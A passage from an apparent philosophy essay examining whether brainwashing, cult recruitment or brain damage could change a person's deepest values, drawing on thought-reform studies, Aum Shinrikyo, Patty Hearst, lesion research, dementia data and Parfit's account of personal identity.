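The Chinese arrested several hundred Western civilians, but Schein estimates that perhaps 50 went through the full process. He calls lasting conversion rare. Of Lifton's 25 Westerners, 15 came out openly confused about what they believed, and the rest seemed either to have accepted Communism or to have resisted it. Three or four years later, most of them were more hostile to Communism than before their arrest. Only one, a Jesuit whom Lifton calls Father Simon, was still clearly a convert.

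Still, Lifton thinks that nobody who went through it ever entirely got rid of the picture of himself that his captors had given him. One priest gave energetic lectures on how well he had resisted, then admitted to Lifton that for months after his release he had seen every staircase as a wonderful place to jump from. Others thought the experience had made them stronger and more sensitive to other people.

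The woman can take some comfort from these results, but they come from an unusual situation. China expelled nearly all of these prisoners, so they returned to families, churches and newspapers that rejected what they had just learned. Schein thinks a new attitude lasts only if it fits the person's other values and the people around them support it. If the prisoners had stayed in China, more of them might have remained converts. The sample may also contain too few converts, because two of the three Lifton came across in Hong Kong refused to discuss their experiences with him.

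The critic can add that even a temporary change could be disastrous. If the woman's captors changed her for six months and she helped to kill a city's population during that time, her horror a year later would not undo the deaths.

### What the captors appealed to

It is much less clear that thought reform changed what the prisoners wanted for its own sake, even while it was working. Lifton reports that an instructor asked a priest whether he believed people should serve others. The priest said he did, and that it was part of his creed. The instructor then asked who had made his bed and swept his floor at the mission, and the priest had to admit that a servant had. The exchange fits Eli Tyre's principle that an argument has to appeal to something a person already wants, since the instructor used the priest's own ideal to make him ashamed of his life.

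Lifton describes a Canadian teacher, the daughter of missionaries, whom he calls Jane Darrow. She came home after more than four years in prison and defended the people who had put her in chains. She had always felt that "something should be done to better the world", and she now thought the new government was doing it. She also believed that the Americans had used germ warfare, because a missionary had said so and she didn't think a man like her father would lie. Her loyalties and many of her beliefs had changed, but her reasons for admiring the Communists came largely from her upbringing. Even in prison, she never fully accepted that she had been a spy, and over time she gave up her more extreme views.

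Another prisoner, whom Lifton calls Professor Castorp, gave way to his captors on almost every political question, but he had never cared much about politics. His passion was his scientific work, and he came out of prison still devoted to it. People under this kind of pressure may first give up what matters least to them, though Castorp's treatment was also milder than most.

Schein points out that the Communists professed ideals hardly anybody could object to, such as peace, unselfishness and the good of humanity. This probably explains some of their success. It also suggests that the main danger is captors exploiting the aims a person already has. The woman already wants peace, so her captors might persuade her that killing certain people was the only way to bring it.

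### Recruits to the Unification Church

In the 1970s many families in Europe and America feared that new religions could achieve similar results without a prison. Some parents paid "deprogrammers", occasionally tens of thousands of dollars, to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they gave up their faith. One of the most notorious groups was the Unification Church, whose members believed that its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, was the Messiah.

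The sociologist Eileen Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, describes how she studied the church. It gave her a list of its British members so that she could choose interviewees at random, and she got her funding elsewhere. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also followed more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter did a similar study in the United States, *Psychological induction into the large-group*. The last London figure in the table comes from a review of Barker's earlier book in The Spectator (1984).

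| Stage | Barker, London area | Galanter, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a first workshop | More than 1,000 | 104 |
| Continued after the first two days | – | 29% |
| Joined the church | About 10% | 9% |
| Were full-time members two years later | About 4% | – |

Out of every 1,000 people who went to a London workshop, about 900 did not join, and 40 were full-time members two years later. Barker concludes that the church's methods were neither irresistible nor irreversible. Members had tried hard to win guests over, never leaving them alone and paying everyone compliments.

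These figures are good evidence that a weekend of flattery and lectures fails to recruit most people, even those curious enough to attend. Critics reply that 4 per cent is a remarkable result when joining may mean giving up a career, and that it is far more than most evangelists achieve. Recruiters in some other places, such as northern California, may also have been more successful than those in London. The visitors were free to leave, unlike Lifton's prisoners.

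The figures also can't show what had changed in the people who stayed. Barker had got to know one of them, Matthew, a Cambridge history graduate who worked long hours handing out tracts and selling flowers. He may have wanted a meaningful life as much as before and believed he had found one. Joining a church usually changes what people believe and who they spend time with, and people make such changes without becoming dangerous.

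Galanter found one difference between the people who joined and those who left late in the process. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the group. If this is generally true, the woman's friends may protect her from recruiters more than her deeper aims do.

### Followers who killed

A low recruitment rate matters less when a group plans to kill people, because a few loyal members may be enough. On 20 March 1995, five members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, and five others drove them. They killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. At the rate Barker found, 250 workshop guests would produce ten full-time members, though very few of those would agree to such an attack.

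Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, adapted the Tibetan Buddhist idea of *poa*, the transfer of a dying person's consciousness to a higher state. He taught that people who went on living in sin would accumulate bad karma and suffer for it in their next lives, so a spiritually advanced person who killed them would be saving them. Someone who believed this could kill out of compassion, like the brother who withholds the penicillin because he thinks it is poison. He might have the same terminal values as the woman, wanting others to be spared suffering and hoping for happiness and a meaningful life himself.

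The doctrine can't be the whole explanation, because the immediate purpose of the attack seems to have been to disrupt a police investigation. Aum also kept followers short of sleep, gave some of them drugs such as LSD, and had killed members who tried to leave. One of the attackers, Ikuo Hayashi, was a heart surgeon. He later testified that on the train he had looked at a woman near him and thought that she would die if he released the gas, and that he was a doctor who had worked to save lives. He released it anyway, but after his arrest he confessed and expressed deep remorse. This suggests that he still cared about strangers, and that his loyalty to Asahara, his fear and his new beliefs overrode that concern. Other attackers may have been different, and remorse in court is not entirely reliable evidence.

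More than 900 people died at Jonestown, a settlement in Guyana, in November 1978, after the American preacher Jim Jones called on his followers to take cyanide. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reports that the babies died first, from poison squirted down their throats, and then the older children. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17. The community had rehearsed the ritual several times, and some people were shot while trying to escape. Jones had told his followers that soldiers would come and torture their children. A mother who believed him might have poisoned her son out of love, while the man beside her might have obeyed because the guards had guns. Jones would not have needed to replace their wish to protect a child or to stay alive.

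Child soldiers are a harder case for the woman. In northern Uganda, the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group, abducted tens of thousands of children and young people. Commanders forced some of them to beat or kill other captives, or even relatives, and told them their families would never take them back. A boy who kills to avoid being killed has not acquired a new terminal value, and many abducted children ran away as soon as they could. But some stayed for years, became loyal to their commanders and took pride in fighting. A boy taken at nine may not yet have developed much concern for strangers, so the rebels may be forming his values more than replacing them. The case therefore tells us less about a grown woman, but it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the values people are born with will reliably grow into decent ones.

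The best-known adult case is Patty Hearst, the granddaughter of a newspaper magnate. She was 19 when a small revolutionary group, the Symbionese Liberation Army, kidnapped her in California in February 1974. Its members kept her blindfolded in a closet for weeks, threatened to kill her and lectured her on politics, and one of them raped her. In April she announced on a recording that she had joined the group, and less than two weeks later she took part in a bank robbery. In May she was sitting alone in a van when shop staff tried to detain two members for shoplifting. She could have driven away, but she fired at the shop so that they could escape.

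Lifton testified about coercive persuasion at Patty Hearst's trial in 1976, but the jury convicted her. Fear probably explains much of what she did in the first months. It explains the shooting at the shop less well, because nobody was guarding her at the time, although she later said her captors had drilled her to react that way. She seems to have formed a real loyalty to the group, at least for a time. After her arrest in September 1975 she gave her occupation as "urban guerrilla", but within months she had turned against the group, and she later lived a fairly conventional life. If her terminal values had changed, it is surprising that they changed back so soon after she was separated from her kidnappers.

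None of these cases clearly shows an adult losing all concern for other people or ceasing to want happiness and meaning. A change in beliefs, loyalties and fears explains what Hayashi and Hearst did at least as well. But they did grave harm, so the woman can't conclude that she is safe from brainwashing just because her deeper aims would probably survive it.

### The dispute over the word

Scholars disagree about whether "brainwashing" is a useful term. Barker wrote in 1986 that those who saw membership of a new religion as something done to a helpless victim were mostly psychologists and psychiatrists, while most sociologists rejected the idea. She thought the first group relied too heavily on former members, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Research had repeatedly found that deprogrammed members condemned their old groups more harshly than people who left on their own.

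Findings can differ greatly depending on who is asked. Langone (2005) compares two surveys of former members of such groups. In one, 70 per cent of the 426 people surveyed had been deprogrammed, compared with only 13 per cent of the 301 people in his own survey.

Richardson adds in *A critique of brainwashing claims* that many of the recruits were well-off and well educated, and that their parents found it easier to believe somebody had tampered with their children's minds than to accept that their children had rejected their own culture. The public was also ready to think badly of such groups. In 1979, a pollster asked people in Washington about several religious movements, including one he had made up, and more than a quarter had an unfavourable view of the invented one.

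The psychiatrist Lifton and the psychologist Schein, who are most often cited in favour of brainwashing, were cautious about it. Lifton rejected the popular image of an irresistible, magical way to control minds. He also complained that people used the word for almost anything, including a woman who came back from Moscow claiming that the Russians were "brainwashing" expectant mothers to prepare them for natural childbirth. Schein thought the Chinese methods were neither new nor irresistible. But Barker didn't think that converts simply made a free choice, and she expected both the person and the surroundings to play a part.

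In *The Instability of Truth* (2025), the historian of science Rebecca Lemov argues that brainwashing does happen. She thinks people misunderstand it when they treat it as a failure of reasoning, because it works largely through emotion and often through trauma. She discusses the Korean War prisoners and Patty Hearst, and finds milder forms of it in social media.

Lemov's emphasis on trauma fits Hearst's case well. A terrified and exhausted person may still have her old values but be unable to act on them, much as someone in great pain may be unable to think about her children. Applying the word "brainwashing" to social media is more questionable. Spending too many hours on a phone can change someone's mood and opinions, but calling this brainwashing makes it harder to say how being locked in a closet or chained is different.

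The woman needs to know whether such treatment, whatever it is called, could lead her to take part in a catastrophic act. It seems that it could, though most people who go through it never do. The unconditional claim is therefore hard to defend, even if nobody has ever had their terminal values replaced.

### Where persuasion ends

Her argument-proof claim depends on being able to tell argument from brainwashing. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, questions whether there is a sharp difference between them. Almost everyone thinks it acceptable to have a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, and most people think it wrong to turn someone into an obedient follower who will betray all their former ideals. Armstrong asks what we should say if the conversation has that effect.

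He accepts that no human can currently do this to most people. But he points out that people have fallen in love in less than ten minutes, and that nobody knows how hard it would be for a much more capable speaker, such as a future AI, to change what somebody wants. We may approve of conversation only because we assume it can do little to change people.

If he is right, it would be better to ask how the change came about, since one can't recognise brainwashing by physical restraint alone. One test is whether the same method would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. Lack of sleep can make a man confess to spying for either side, and flattery can attract someone to any church. The question about the priest's servant is different, because it would not have swayed a priest who made his own bed.

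This test doesn't give a clear answer for thought reform, because prison had already worn the priest down when he heard the instructor's argument. A rested priest might have replied that he paid his servant fairly and spent the time he saved teaching children. The argument was real, but his exhaustion probably made it seem stronger than it was. Influences that bypass reasons also aren't always bad. Nobody would want to deprogramme a woman who falls in love in ten minutes, even though she has come to care about someone for his own sake without hearing any argument.

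So the woman has to decide how much her claim covers. It may well be true if it covers only sound arguments that she hears when she is rested and free to check them, but then it doesn't protect her from a gifted liar. If it covers anything anyone could ever say to her, she is claiming she could resist even speeches nobody has written yet.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. But a change in people's opinions or donations does not show that their terminal values have changed. Someone may give to a charity because she has just learned that it helps people she already cared about.

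## What brain damage does to a person's values

Brain damage seems to be the critic's best case against the unconditional claim, because the woman could argue with a captor or refuse a pill but couldn't resist a stroke in either way. However, the changes brain damage causes vary widely in how dangerous they are to other people.

Suppose that before her injury she checked on a sick neighbour every day. Afterwards she might not care whether he got better, which would be a loss of concern. She might still care but throw a plate at him when he annoyed her, because she had lost some self-control. She might care and keep her temper but never fetch his medicine, because she had lost foresight and what would happen tomorrow no longer affected what she did today. Or she might gain a new aim, such as owning his silver spoons. Only the loss of concern and the new aim are changes in her terminal values.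 If she lost self-control or foresight, she might want the same things as before but be much worse at pursuing them.

### The regions that matter most

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies at the bottom of the frontal lobes, near the midline and just above the eyes. Its cells register the emotional value of what a person sees and hears, according to *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007), and it sends signals to deeper parts of the brain that produce bodily emotional responses, such as sweating. The overlapping orbitofrontal cortex helps track reward and punishment. The amygdala, an almond-shaped structure deep in each temporal lobe, helps process emotions, especially fear. The uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres, connects the amygdala to the orbitofrontal cortex.

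Zimmerman's Connie, who can't walk past a bleeding child, illustrates how these regions might work together. Her amygdala helps make the screams alarming, and the uncinate fasciculus carries the signal forward to her ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which gives it weight against her wish to get home. If part of this system failed, she might know that the child was hurt and that people ought to help, without feeling moved to help.

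Researchers have linked aggression to regions in all four lobes of the brain, and losing one of these regions doesn't reliably make a person cruel. A rare disease destroyed both amygdalae of an American woman known as SM. She feels very little fear, but she is friendly and unusually trusting of strangers.

### Phineas Gage and patient EVR

Phineas Gage is the most famous case, and much of what people say about him is wrong. In September 1848 he was 25 and led a crew blasting rock for a railway in Vermont. An explosion drove an iron bar more than a metre long through his left cheek and out of the top of his head. He survived. Twenty years later his doctor, John Harlow, reported that Gage had become fitful, profane and impatient, that he kept making plans and dropping them, and that his friends said he was "no longer Gage".

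The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan found very little in the records to support later writers' portrayal of Gage as a drunken drifter who couldn't hold a job. Gage worked at a livery stable for about a year and a half and then drove stagecoaches in Chile for about seven years. A driver had to manage a team of horses, keep to a timetable and deal with passengers, so Gage had probably recovered much of his self-control and foresight before he died in 1860. Nothing in the records suggests that he was dangerous. *The neurobiology of moral sense* treats his case as an unequivocal demonstration that moral judgment depends on particular systems in the brain, but a few hundred words by one doctor are little evidence for such a strong conclusion.

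In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described EVR, an accountant who had surgery at 35 for a tumour pressing on both frontal lobes. The operation left him with extensive damage to the ventromedial region. His IQ stayed well above average, but he put his savings into a business with a man others had warned him about, and went bankrupt. He lost one job after another. His marriage ended, and so did a second one he had rushed into. He could spend hours comparing restaurants' menus and seating and still not choose one.

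In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio reported that EVR did at least as well as other people on questions about how to handle awkward social situations, what the consequences of an action would be, and what someone should do in a moral dilemma. But this knowledge did little to guide his life.

Damasio's colleagues devised a card game that measures the problem. Players choose cards from four decks, two risky and two safe, without knowing how the decks differ.

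| Type of deck | Winnings per card | Winnings over ten cards | Losses over ten cards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| Safe | $50 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

Most people come to prefer the safe decks. EVR and patients like him kept choosing the risky ones, some even after they could say which decks were bad. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a risky deck, but the patients didn't. Damasio concluded that people normally depend on such bodily warnings when making decisions, although other researchers dispute how much the warnings matter.

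Neurologists sometimes call EVR's condition "acquired sociopathy", a name that makes him sound more dangerous than he was. His bad decisions hurt his family, but they hurt him most. If the woman had his injury, she might ruin her life and still think that killing people was wrong.

### Two people injured as babies

In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues, including Damasio, described a more worrying pattern in two adults whose brains were damaged in infancy. The woman, aged 20, had been run over by a car at 15 months. The man, aged 23, had had a tumour removed from his frontal lobe at three months. Both had normal intelligence and had grown up in stable homes with educated parents, and their brothers and sisters were doing well. But both lied, stole and could be aggressive, and neither seemed to feel guilt. Each had a child and took little interest in it.

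Unlike EVR, the patients Anderson's team studied also did badly on tests of moral reasoning. When asked whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, for example, they thought mainly about whether he would be punished, as young children do. This suggests that people need the ventromedial region to learn moral rules, but can still recite rules they learned before it was damaged.

There were only two patients, and an unusual upbringing can do harm that parents don't report. If the pattern is general, an injury now would probably spare what the woman knows about right and wrong. The two patients, like the boys whom rebels abducted in Uganda, may never have developed adult values.

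### What people without guilt still refuse

Koenigs and colleagues tested what people can do with this surviving knowledge. They gave 50 imaginary scenarios to six people who had damaged the ventromedial region on both sides as adults, twelve with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve with none. According to interviews and relatives, five of the six had severely impaired empathy and guilt, and the sixth had milder problems. But all six were usually in a normal mood, and their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. This is a problem for anyone who relies on happiness to keep people's values stable, because these people had lost much of their capacity for guilt without becoming unhappy.

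Eight of the scenarios were easy. One asked whether the participant would abandon their baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. All six patients rejected the harmful act in all eight, and so did the other participants, with a single exception.

The difference appeared in thirteen harder scenarios, such as whether to smother one's baby to save other people. The patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of uninjured participants. If an uninjured person had a 40 per cent chance of approving, a patient's chance would be about 76 per cent. When the harm was less direct, as in steering a runaway boxcar towards one person and away from five, the patients answered much like everyone else.

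Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew, to increase people's welfare and not to hurt anyone. These rules conflicted only in the hard scenarios, and the patients lacked the horror that stops most people from killing with their own hands. In Frankfurt's terms, pushing a man off a bridge may no longer have been unthinkable for them. They weren't willing to harm others for their own convenience, but someone like them might be easier to convince that killing a few people, or perhaps very many, was necessary to prevent something worse.

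Other patients can change in the opposite direction. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, were less willing than others to approve of harming one person to help more people, and showed more emotional arousal. So brain damage that affects moral judgment doesn't always make people more willing to kill.

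Nobody knows what any of these patients would really do. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that the dilemmas had no consequences. When patients with ventromedial damage played a game for real money, they were more likely than others to reject an unfair share, even though refusing meant getting nothing. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger. The injury might therefore have two different effects, leading the same patient to approve of a killing after calm reflection and to hit someone in a temper.

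### A tumour that grew back

Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow reported the clearest case of a change in values that later reversed. In 2000 a 40-year-old teacher in Virginia began collecting child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him and let him choose treatment over prison, but the programme expelled him for propositioning people there. The night before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache and said he was afraid he would rape his landlady. Doctors found a large tumour pressing on his right orbitofrontal cortex.

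After surgeons removed the tumour, the man's urges disappeared. He completed a treatment programme and went home about seven months later. Then the headaches came back, and he began secretly collecting pornography again. A scan showed that the tumour had regrown, and a second operation ended the behaviour.

This is much better evidence than a single change after an injury, since a coincidence is unlikely to have followed the tumour so closely both times. The tumour's exact effect is less clear. It may have given the man a new aim, since he said he had never been attracted to children before. But he had been interested in pornography since adolescence, and Burns and Swerdlow thought the tumour had made an existing interest worse by weakening his impulse control. He knew throughout that what he was doing was wrong, and he asked for help because he was afraid of what he might do, so he seems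 to have kept at least some of the values that made him condemn it.

### The dispute over Charles Whitman

On 1 August 1966 Charles Whitman, a student and former Marine, shot people from the tower of the University of Texas in Austin, having killed his mother and his wife during the night. He killed 16 people altogether before the police shot him. He had left a note asking for an autopsy to find out whether his violent urges had a physical cause, and the pathologists found a brain tumour.

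According to *Forensic neuropathology* (2026), the tumour was small and pressed on Whitman's amygdala, but most of the experts on the case stressed that nobody could link it to the shootings. The press nevertheless treated it as the explanation. A commission appointed by the governor of Texas said it could conceivably have contributed.

Whitman's own account gives the tumour theory some support. He wrote that he had been having unusual and irrational thoughts, and he seems to have been puzzled by them. But he also had a violent father, had hit his wife and had been taking amphetamines. We can't tell from a single case whether he would have killed without the tumour.

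Even if the tumour mattered, he may still have cared about some people. He wrote that he loved his wife and didn't want her to suffer alone after his death. This may have been self-deception, but if he meant it, he killed her partly to spare her suffering, which is closer to the reasoning of Smart's ruler than to indifference.

Filley discusses a similar dispute about Robert Card, who killed 18 people in Lewiston, Maine, in October 2023. An autopsy found extensive damage to the white matter of his brain, and some neurologists suggested the damage had contributed to the shootings. But Card's relatives had been warning for months that he was becoming paranoid. A man who believes strangers are persecuting him may attack them without any change in his terminal values, whatever caused the belief.

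### Lesions that came before crimes

In *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018) searched the medical literature and found 17 people whose crimes were clearly linked in time to a brain lesion (an area of damage). Twelve of them had committed violent crimes such as assault, rape or murder. In 15 cases the records showed no crime before the lesion, and in the other two the criminal behaviour stopped after treatment.

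No single brain region was damaged in all 17 people, and at least seven of the lesions lay entirely outside the ventromedial and orbitofrontal areas. The researchers therefore traced each lesion onto a standard map of the brain, used scans of healthy people to find which other regions normally become more or less active together with the damaged spot, and compared the 17 results. All the lesions belonged to one network. Lesions that cause four other conditions did not share this network. Another 23 offenders, for whom the order of lesion and crime was less certain, had lesions in the same network.

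Darby and colleagues found that this network overlaps with regions people use to make moral decisions, weigh up rewards or work out what others are thinking, but not with those they use for empathy or for controlling their thoughts. This might suggest that the offenders kept their concern for others and their self-control, although a map of average connections in healthy people can't show a particular patient's motives.

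Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) think self-control did play a part. Their paper, *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, applied the same method to 61 people who became aggressive or irritable after a lesion, including 29 from the earlier research on crime. The lesions formed two groups. In 14 people, they were connected to regions involved in motivation, and resembled lesions that leave patients awake but barely able to speak or move. In the other 47, they were connected to regions involved in self-restraint, and 25 of these people had reportedly committed crimes. The two studies share many cases, so their disagreement is due more to interpretation than to differences between the patients.

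In 2025 Isaiah Kletenik, Filley and colleagues studied the nerve fibres that connect brain regions. They compared 17 cases, apparently the same ones Darby had found, with 706 people whose lesions had caused other problems, such as memory loss or depression (Kelley (2025), in *Study finds link between brain injury and criminal behavior*). The offenders' lesions most often damaged the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of these fibres. Filley adds that other researchers have linked strokes in this bundle to a loss of empathy. This makes it plausible that some of the offenders had lost concern for others, although it isn't direct evidence that they had.

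Both studies rely on published cases, which is a serious limitation. As one scientist told the Science Media Centre, doctors tend to publish a case when they think the lesion explains the crime. Suppose 100,000 people had lesions in the network and 300 of them committed a violent crime. Journals might report 17 of the 300 and none of the 99,700 who hurt nobody. Those reports could help to show which lesions precede violent crimes, but not how likely someone with such a lesion is to commit one. Michael Fox, who worked on both studies, admitted that the researchers did not yet know the predictive value of the approach (Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017)).

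### How many injured people become violent

Studies that start with injuries instead of crimes give a better idea of the risk. Jordan Grafman and colleagues compared 279 Vietnam veterans who had penetrating head wounds with 57 uninjured veterans. Those with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes scored higher for aggression than both the uninjured men and those with damage elsewhere. But the difference came mostly from angry confrontations rather than physical assaults, and a bigger wound didn't mean more aggression.

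Seena Fazel and colleagues used Swedish national records to follow 22,914 people after a traumatic brain injury. About 9 per cent were later convicted of a violent crime, compared with about 3 per cent of similar people in the general population. Part of this difference probably comes from family background or from a way of life that makes head injuries more likely. When the researchers compared the injured people with their uninjured siblings, the odds of a conviction were about twice as high, rather than three times. Head injury therefore still seems to add to the risk of violence.

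Studies of dementia provide evidence about people who had often been law-abiding for decades before they fell ill. Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, searched the records of 2,397 patients at a San Francisco clinic for behaviour that began during their illness and could have got them into trouble with the law. The behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia damages brain regions important for emotion and social conduct, while the semantic form mainly destroys knowledge of words and objects.

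| Diagnosis | Patients | Any criminal behaviour | Violence, including threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontotemporal dementia, behavioural form | 171 | 37.4% | 6.4% |
| Frontotemporal dementia, semantic form | 89 | 27.0% | 3.4% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 545 | 7.7% | 2.0% |

The first row is less alarming once one sees what the patients did. One woman kept going onto private land after being told to stay away, and she enjoyed emptying bags of rubbish from a moving car and watching each piece bounce on the road. A man pestered strangers for their telephone numbers and told the police he felt no remorse. Others stole things or urinated in public. About half of the violence in this group was only verbal, so perhaps five or six of the 171 patients physically attacked anyone.

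*Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 studies and found that, on average, just over half of people with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia showed criminal behaviour. Most of the offences were minor. In Finland, people with frontotemporal dementia or Alzheimer's disease committed more crimes than the general population in the years before their diagnosis. After diagnosis, their rates were no higher than the general population's, and mostly lower. Families may have begun to supervise them, and they were also becoming less able to act on their own.

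Physical aggression doesn't have to come from a loss of concern, either. In a separate group of Swedish patients, it was more common in Alzheimer's disease than in frontotemporal dementia, according to Liljegren's thesis. A woman who no longer recognises her nurse may hit him because she thinks he is attacking her.

### Which changes the evidence shows

There is strong evidence for a loss of self-control, which appears in the veterans' outbursts, in dementia and probably in Burns and Swerdlow's patient. Evidence for a loss of foresight is also good, at least if foresight includes letting future results affect present choices. EVR could predict consequences perfectly well when asked. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain-damaged patients, similarly concludes that people with ventromedial damage fail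 to foresee the effects of what they do or to respond emotionally to them.

Loss of concern is harder to establish because concern has more than one part. Koenigs's patients clearly had less empathy and guilt, but it is unclear whether they still wanted other people to live for those people's own sake. Their answers to the easy scenarios could reflect that wish, or only a memory that abandoning a baby is wrong. The man who collected telephone numbers may not have cared that he was frightening people, or may not have noticed. Researchers would have to find out whether such patients make sacrifices to help others when nobody is watching. Still, relatives' reports make it likely that some patients lose much of their concern for others, and not just the ability to act on it.

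Some people seem to gain new aims, though usually odd or trivial ones. Patients with semantic dementia can become obsessed with sweets, or so attracted to small, shiny objects that they open strangers' cars to take the coins. A patient who spends her days looking for shiny things probably wants them for their own sake. These desires tend to be for simple things close at hand. None of the studies or cases here shows brain damage giving a previously peaceful adult a settled wish for millions of people to die.

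### Whether an injured person could carry out a catastrophe

The critic doesn't need such a wish, because he could say that an injury only has to remove whatever made the woman refuse. She would then be free to kill for ordinary reasons such as money or promotion. His argument has good support. Her intelligence might survive, as EVR's did, and so might her usual mood and enjoyment of things, as they did in the woman who threw rubbish from her car. Patients with behavioural frontotemporal dementia often do fairly well on tests of memory and planning, and can say that what they did was wrong. So a person can lose much of their concern for others and still want fun or happiness, and that wish alone gives no protection once the concern has gone.

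The woman can reply that organising the deaths of millions takes years of patience, secrecy and cooperation, and that EVR couldn't keep a job. Someone who shouts at colleagues, takes their belongings and doesn't plan ahead is unlikely to build a weapon or lead a movement. These difficulties get worse as dementia advances, and people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease often lose the ability to commit any coordinated crime (*Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates*). The brain damage that changes a person's values most will therefore often make them less able to cause a catastrophe.

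But this is only a tendency. Whitman took guns, food and water up the tower, so if his tumour did contribute, he could still plan for a day's killing. Frontotemporal dementia can also begin years before anyone diagnoses it, while the patient still has a job and other people's trust. A head of state in that condition would already have weapons and an army. He would only have to give an order, and people with healthy brains could do the planning.

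## Whether a changed mind counts against the claim

Given the cases of imprisonment and tumours, the woman could drop the unconditional claim without feeling that she had lost much. She might say she meant only that killing millions goes against everything she values, not that nothing could turn her into a killer. If captors or a tumour destroyed her concern for other people, whoever did the killing afterwards would not have her values, and might not even be her. Similarly, if someone secretly replaced her dog with one that bites, the bites would tell us nothing about her own dog.

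Her critic answers that she brought up her deeper aims to reassure people about what she might do. If that reassurance ends whenever her aims change, it fails when people need it, so it guarantees nothing.

Her reply also applies only to people whose values changed. Ikuo Hayashi, the surgeon who released sarin on the Tokyo subway, seems to have kept caring about strangers. If she did what he did for the same reasons, she couldn't say that the killer had values that weren't hers.

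### Parfit's young Russian

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Derek Parfit (1973) imagines a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think he has ceased to exist and regard her husband as only his later self.

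The husband's ideals do fade. In middle age he asks his wife to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. Most people think that someone who has received a promise can waive it, as long as his judgment is clear. A smoker who asked a friend to withhold his cigarettes, and now begs for them, can't release the friend so easily, because addiction clouds his judgment. But the husband is in his right mind. Parfit says the wife might still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married, and he is no longer there to release her.

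Her attitude makes more sense on what Parfit calls the Complex View of personal identity. On this view, being the same person over time consists in physical and psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits, and these can be stronger or weaker. Parfit compares a person to a nation. Once historians know how far England's people and political system continued after the Norman Conquest, there is nothing more to learn about whether the old nation survived. On the rival Simple View, identity is a further fact beyond these connections, and it holds either completely or not at all. Parfit claims only that the Complex View makes the wife's attitude more plausible, not that it proves her right.

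This gives the woman a respectable way to say "that wouldn't be me". But on the Complex View, we learn nothing new about the killer by deciding whether to call her the same woman. Suppose she still remembers her childhood, still phones her sister on Sundays and now wants millions of people dead. Anyone who knows this already knows what matters about her.

Parfit makes a similar distinction about punishment. He suggests that a convict whose character has changed a great deal since his crime may deserve less punishment, or even none. But whether to detain him to prevent more crimes depends on what he is like now. The same applies to a once gentle woman who has become dangerous, since her past gentleness doesn't protect the people who live near her today.

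In a real-life version of the wife's problem, Franklin-Hall asks whether the people who make decisions for someone with dementia should follow the values he used to have or the way he sees things now. Those people can disagree about that and still agree on what he is likely to do tomorrow.

The young Russian wanted the peasants to get the land, so he drew up a document rather than rely on the reply that a later man with changed ideals wouldn't be him. Like Gandhi's oath to stop after five murder pills, the document would hold him to a standard he expected to lose, though it would have worked just as well for worse ideals.

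### When relatives say that someone isn't the same person

Many people seem to agree with the young Russian that moral change goes deeper than other kinds. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked 148 Americans to read about Jim, who needs a brain transplant after a car accident, and to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that the patient was still Jim. The average was 2.3 when the operation had no effect on his mind, 3.7 when he lost his memories of his own life, and 4.8 when he lost his moral conscience. In another experiment, 209 people judged how much a pill that removed one trait would change a person. The average was 64 per cent for empathy with other people's suffering and 53 per cent for cherished memories of time with parents. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online record of repeated studies, lists one successful replication,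 from 2025.

Since brain transplants are hypothetical, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked about real patients. They recruited 248 people through online support groups for the families and friends of people with one of three diseases. About three-quarters described a spouse or partner. One of the diseases, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, served as a comparison because it mainly destroys control of the muscles. The table gives the average answers.

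| Question and scale | Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (58) | Alzheimer's disease (114) | Frontotemporal dementia (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 = not at all, 4 = all the time) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
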